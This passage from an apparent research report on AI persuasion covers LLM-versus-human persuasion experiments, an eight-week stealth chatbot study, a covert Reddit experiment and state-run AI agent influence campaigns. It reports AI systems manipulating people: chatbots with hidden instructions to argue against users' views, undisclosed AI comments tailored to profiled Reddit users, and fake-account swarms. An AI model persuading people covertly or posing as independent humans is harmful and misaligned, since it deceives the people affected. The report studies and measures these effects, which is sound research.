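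A researcher could build the corrected reaction into the simulator and run it again. That may well improve the simulation, but calibration then becomes a heuristic repair again, because nobody has compared the new network's results with human data.

To correct an estimate for a whole network, the researcher has to pair each human network with a simulated one. Groups of real people would use the platform for several rounds, some with a persuader and some without, and a simulation would copy each group's members and connections. The same formula then applies, but $n$ counts networks instead of people. Suppose there are 40 human networks of 30 people each, half of them with a persuader, and average stances vary between networks with a standard deviation of 8 points. The persuader's estimated effect would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, even with 1,200 participants. If the simulated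 and human networks had a correlation of 0.5, unlimited simulation would lower the standard error to about 2.2 points.

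## From persuasion in a study to influence in the world

A corrected simulation estimates how much a message persuades people who read it because a researcher asked them to. A real campaign also has to reach people who never asked for its messages and hold their attention while opponents compete for it. Experiments have measured the effects of reading a message or having a conversation fairly well, but researchers know much less about how well campaigns reach people and hold their attention.

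### Written messages

Social posts are written messages, so experiments with short texts are the closest match to a simulated feed. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested messages of under 200 words written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The messages moved support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* compares models with human persuaders. It pools 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Hedges' g is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a small correction for sample size. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 is half a point. So the models were about as persuasive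 as people on average, which is different from having no effect.

The results varied widely around the average, and about three quarters of that variation was more than chance would explain. The meta-analysis can't show whether it came from the format, the model or the topic. Seven of the comparisons used single messages, and five of those used models from the GPT-3 family. The other five comparisons used conversations, all with GPT-4 or Claude. A statistical model that combined all three factors explained 82% of the variation between studies, but with only 12 data points, a model with several factors can easily fit well by chance.

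### Conversations

Conversations usually persuade more than single messages. In the large comparison of models on British adults, they were 41% to 52% more persuasive, depending on the model, as Simon notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can persuade better than people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

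| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations.

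The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it match the debaters' message length and response time. Its normal messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

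Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. The limits on length and speed cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the groups of persuaders that made more claims were also more persuasive. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed length and speed together and never varied the number of claims on its own. Longer messages could also persuade by giving the AI more room to answer objections.

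The restricted version is more relevant to a simulated feed. A 280-character post holds about 50 words, so a persuader agent on such a platform loses much of the advantage that models have in conversation. The restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, but it did so over a whole conversation of short messages, with someone who answered each one.

The advantage also extended to a small real decision in the fourth experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 17 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

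### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when they haven't. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had a favourite chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. After four weeks, which gave participants time to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

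- The control group kept using the ordinary chatbot.
- The stealth group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. The other groups chatted about autumn instead.

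The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The table shows the shift toward the side the chatbot argued for.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
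| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect was significant in the one-sided test that Kalla and colleagues used, but would fall just short of significance in a two-sided test. The estimate of 1 percentage point is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The experiment rules out an effect close to 21 points, but not one of 2 or 3 points, which could decide many elections.

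The effect was small partly because conversations seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered UBI, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

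Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole result. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people whom the instructions caused to hear it. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they moved no further.

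The argument itself was probably too slight. The sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words in the stealth conversations, compared with 212 in the open ones. A passing remark about UBI in a conversation about household budgets is a much weaker treatment than several minutes of debate.

Timing also affects the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas people in the stealth group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. The stealth effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. The effect seems to fade, although people who talk about economics just before a survey may differ from other users.

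A side experiment measured fading more directly. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would drop to about 0.22, more than six times the stealth effect. Fading therefore explains some of the gap, but not most.

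Members of the stealth group were also more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, and the two groups sent about the same number of messages. But a company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make its campaign easier to detect.

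### From a chatbot to a feed

The experiment doesn't estimate the effect of posts in a feed. The chatbot could bring up UBI only when its user raised a suitable subject, but a persuader account can post about it every hour. It can also reply to strangers, and a hundred such accounts can make an opinion look popular. Kalla and colleagues didn't test any of these tactics. On the other hand, their participants had used the chatbot for a month and had a reason to read its replies. A post from an unknown account competes for attention with everything else on the screen, and readers can scroll past it in a second.

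Given the experiment's results, researchers should expect many simulated networks to overstate a campaign's effect, even if the agents react exactly as people do in survey experiments. In these simulations, the persuader's message reaches an agent as part of a prompt that the model processes in full, and the researcher asks for a stance soon afterward. These conditions resemble the open conversation more than the eight weeks of ordinary use.

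### Covert comments on Reddit

An experiment on ChangeMyView came closer to testing persuader agents on a real platform, but the researchers didn't tell the forum's users about it while it was running. According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. A program wrote 16 possible replies to each post, a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament, and an account published it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

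The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on the forum's past successful comments.

The forum marks a changed mind with a "delta". Personalised replies earned one 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies from the specially trained model 9%, and ordinary human comments 3%. The personalised rate would have ranked in the 98th percentile among the forum's most successful users.

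The gap is large, but the experiment had no randomly assigned human replies for comparison. The human figure comes from comments that people chose to write, some probably in seconds, while the program always posted the best of its 16 drafts. The researchers also dropped 583 posts that someone later deleted, more than half of the total. If the three groups were equally large and every deleted post counted as a failure, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. The human rate would also fall under this rule, so the AI would probably still be ahead.

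A delta also measures something narrower than influence on a network. The posters had invited strangers to challenge them, so the forum provided an opportunity to argue and an attentive reader, both of which the chatbot in the UBI experiment lacked. Posters can award a delta for a partial change of mind, and nobody measured whether the change lasted. The results don't cover the many people who read the comments without replying.

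The ethical objection is that the forum's users never consented. They thought they were debating people, and the researchers profiled some of them without their knowledge. *Can AI Change Your View?* states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study and that a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, but these checks didn't give users the chance to refuse. *How Far Did They Go?*, a later analysis of the comments, describes the experiment as discontinued after an ethical backlash. Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the AI comments, so other researchers can study the tactics, but the success rates still come from an experiment that was halted.

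The UBI experiment shows a more acceptable way to study hidden persuasion. Its participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but they didn't know when or on what topic. The warning may have made them warier and reduced the effect.

### From reach to effect

A campaign's effect on a whole population depends on five things. Ignoring differences between people, the average shift is roughly

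$$S = r \times a \times e \times k - S_{\text{rival}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the population that the message reaches, $a$ is the share of those reached who pay attention to it, $e$ is the average effect on those who do, and $k$ is the fraction of the effect that lasts until it matters, for example until election day. $S_{\text{rival}}$ is the shift that opposing messages produce. The first four factors multiply, so a very persuasive message has little overall effect if almost nobody reads it.

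| Factor | On a real platform | In a typical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Depends on followers, ranking, moderation and money | Follows from the network and feed rule that the researcher chose |
| Attention | People skip most of what they see | The model processes every post in its prompt |
| Effect per exposure | Experiments on people can measure it | The agents' reaction stands in for it |
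| Persistence | Effects fade over days and weeks | The stance probe often comes while the posts are still in the prompt |
| Counter-messaging | Rivals, friends and the news all respond | Present only if the researcher adds it |

Simulations neglect attention the most. Agents may react more to posts at the top of a feed, but they never log off or leave the platform for a week. Persistence is the next most neglected, because a ten-round run has no equivalent of three weeks of ordinary life. Simulations do model reach, but often with unrealistic values, such as a population in which one account in five is a campaign bot.

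Reach may matter more than message quality. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. A simulation that gives every persuader the same reach therefore measures only the smaller source of variation.

### An illustration with campaign chatbots

Chatbots that text voters allow a rough calculation. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to a chatbot. Suppose that everyone who replied moved by 21 percentage points, as in the open conversation about UBI, and that nobody else moved:

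$$0.017 \times 21 \approx 0.36 \text{ percentage points}$$

A campaign that texted a million people would gain the support of about 3,600 of them, or 0.36 percent. This figure is a share of voters and is unrelated to the 0.36 standard deviations above. The example is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in any election.

The result depends heavily on the reply rate. In Wisconsin, a chatbot supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes a partner at a texting company who puts the reply rate at 5–10% but also reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1% per text. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts or if the company doesn't count every reply as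 a conversation.

| Reply rate | Average shift across everyone targeted |
|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 0.19 points |
| 1.7% (the campaign Tadepalli cites) | 0.36 points |
| 5–10% (the company's figure) | 1.05–2.1 points |

Even the lowest of these estimates may be too high, because the 21-point shift came from paid participants discussing an issue on which few people have firm opinions. Voters' views of candidates are harder to change. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved just over two points toward Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. Many people who reply to a text write only a line or two. Tadepalli says 10–20% of repliers stayed engaged for an hour or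 more. If only 15% of repliers had a conversation long enough to move them by 21 points, the average shift would fall from 0.36 points to about 0.05. It would shrink further as the effect faded and the other side responded.

The calculated total could also be too low, because it gives no weight to people who read the text without replying. If the first message moved each of them by 0.1 points, that would add almost 0.1 points to the total. On a social platform, silent readers usually far outnumber those who reply, so a small effect on each of them could add up to more than a large effect on the few who reply.

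### The dispute

If campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman tool for changing minds, Tadepalli argues, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli looks for them in several places:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily.
- Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If AI ads had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls instead.
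- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else did.

Tadepalli thinks experiments are an easy setting for persuasion because participants have volunteered their attention. Simon argues similarly that persuasiveness is the easy part, and cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is useful but limited, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a better model doesn't remove.

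Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that coordinated groups of AI agents could pose as many independent people and create a false impression of public agreement. They worry less about a single message persuading people than about people misjudging what everyone else thinks.

Campaigns of roughly this kind now exist. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (New York Times, 18 September 2026), Frenkel, Tan and Volz report that Iran, China and groups in Israel used freely available Chinese models to run hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages with little human help. They call the campaigns crude. Accounts linked to Iran gained 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, according to Haberler's *NYT, İran, Çin ve İsrail'in yapay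 zekayla etki kampanyası yürüttüğünü iddia etti* (2026).

If an account's followers are real people, they are evidence of some reach, but not that anyone changed their mind. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, an Israeli company, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and got about 1,000 of them working. A co-founder told the Times that the agents had not been very successful at increasing engagement, and that the project was defensive research. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, so even a successful campaign might have left average opinion unchanged.

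The two sides disagree less than they seem to. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns (production), but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion (persuasion). The Times investigation is good evidence of production, whereas Tadepalli's examples concern persuasion.

### What weak aggregate evidence can rule out

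Tadepalli's evidence counts strongly against very large effects. If AI ads or chatbots had moved whole electorates by 10 or 20 points, someone would almost certainly have noticed. The evidence is much weaker against effects of a fraction of a point, the size that the illustration suggests.

The polling argument shows why. We can't tell from Republicans' heavy losses how they would have done without the ads, and they might have lost by half a point more. Comparing the result with the polls doesn't help either, because voters whom an ad won over in September would have told pollsters their new preference in October. The ad would then have raised both the poll and the result equally. Only persuasion in the last days, or among people whom pollsters miss, would appear as a polling error.

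Polls are also too imprecise to detect an effect this small. Suppose that polling errors vary between races with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that AI campaigning adds 0.36 points to one party's result in half of the races. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 1,900 races with AI campaigning and another 1,900 without it. The US House of Representatives has only 435 seats. Real polling errors also tend to run in the same direction across many races in one year, which makes the comparison even harder.

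The advertising figures don't isolate the effect that the experiments tested. A campaign that uses AI to make a video is mainly producing an ordinary ad more cheaply, and viewers can't ask the video questions. Political ads also have small effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point, but notes that such shifts can matter a great deal in close races. When both parties use similar tools, the effects may cancel out, so the result can stay the same even if both sides persuaded voters.

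Evidence from influence operations has a different weakness, because OpenAI can describe only the campaigns that used its models and that it caught. Campaigns that pass for ordinary users are the hardest to catch, and operators who download an open model don't appear in OpenAI's records. The first report also covers campaigns from 2024 or earlier, before agents could run every stage. Tadepalli's other example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured their effect.

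None of this is evidence that the campaigns worked. Anyone who claims that swarms of agents are shifting elections has to show the shift, and the difficulty of detecting small effects isn't evidence that they exist. The available evidence is consistent with either no effect or a small one, so it can't settle whether AI campaigns could decide a close race.

Platforms could get better evidence from real influence campaigns without adding any manipulation of their own. When a platform discovers a network of fake accounts, it could immediately hide the network's posts from a random half of the users who would have seen them, remove the accounts for everyone a few weeks later, and survey both halves. The difference between the halves would show the campaign's effect on people using their normal feeds, where they pay their usual amount of attention and also see opposing messages. Leaving the posts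 visible to the other half would need its own ethical review, since the platform would be delaying a removal it could have made. Without a baseline survey, the platform would also need about 300,000 answers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 percentage points in support for a candidate near 50%.
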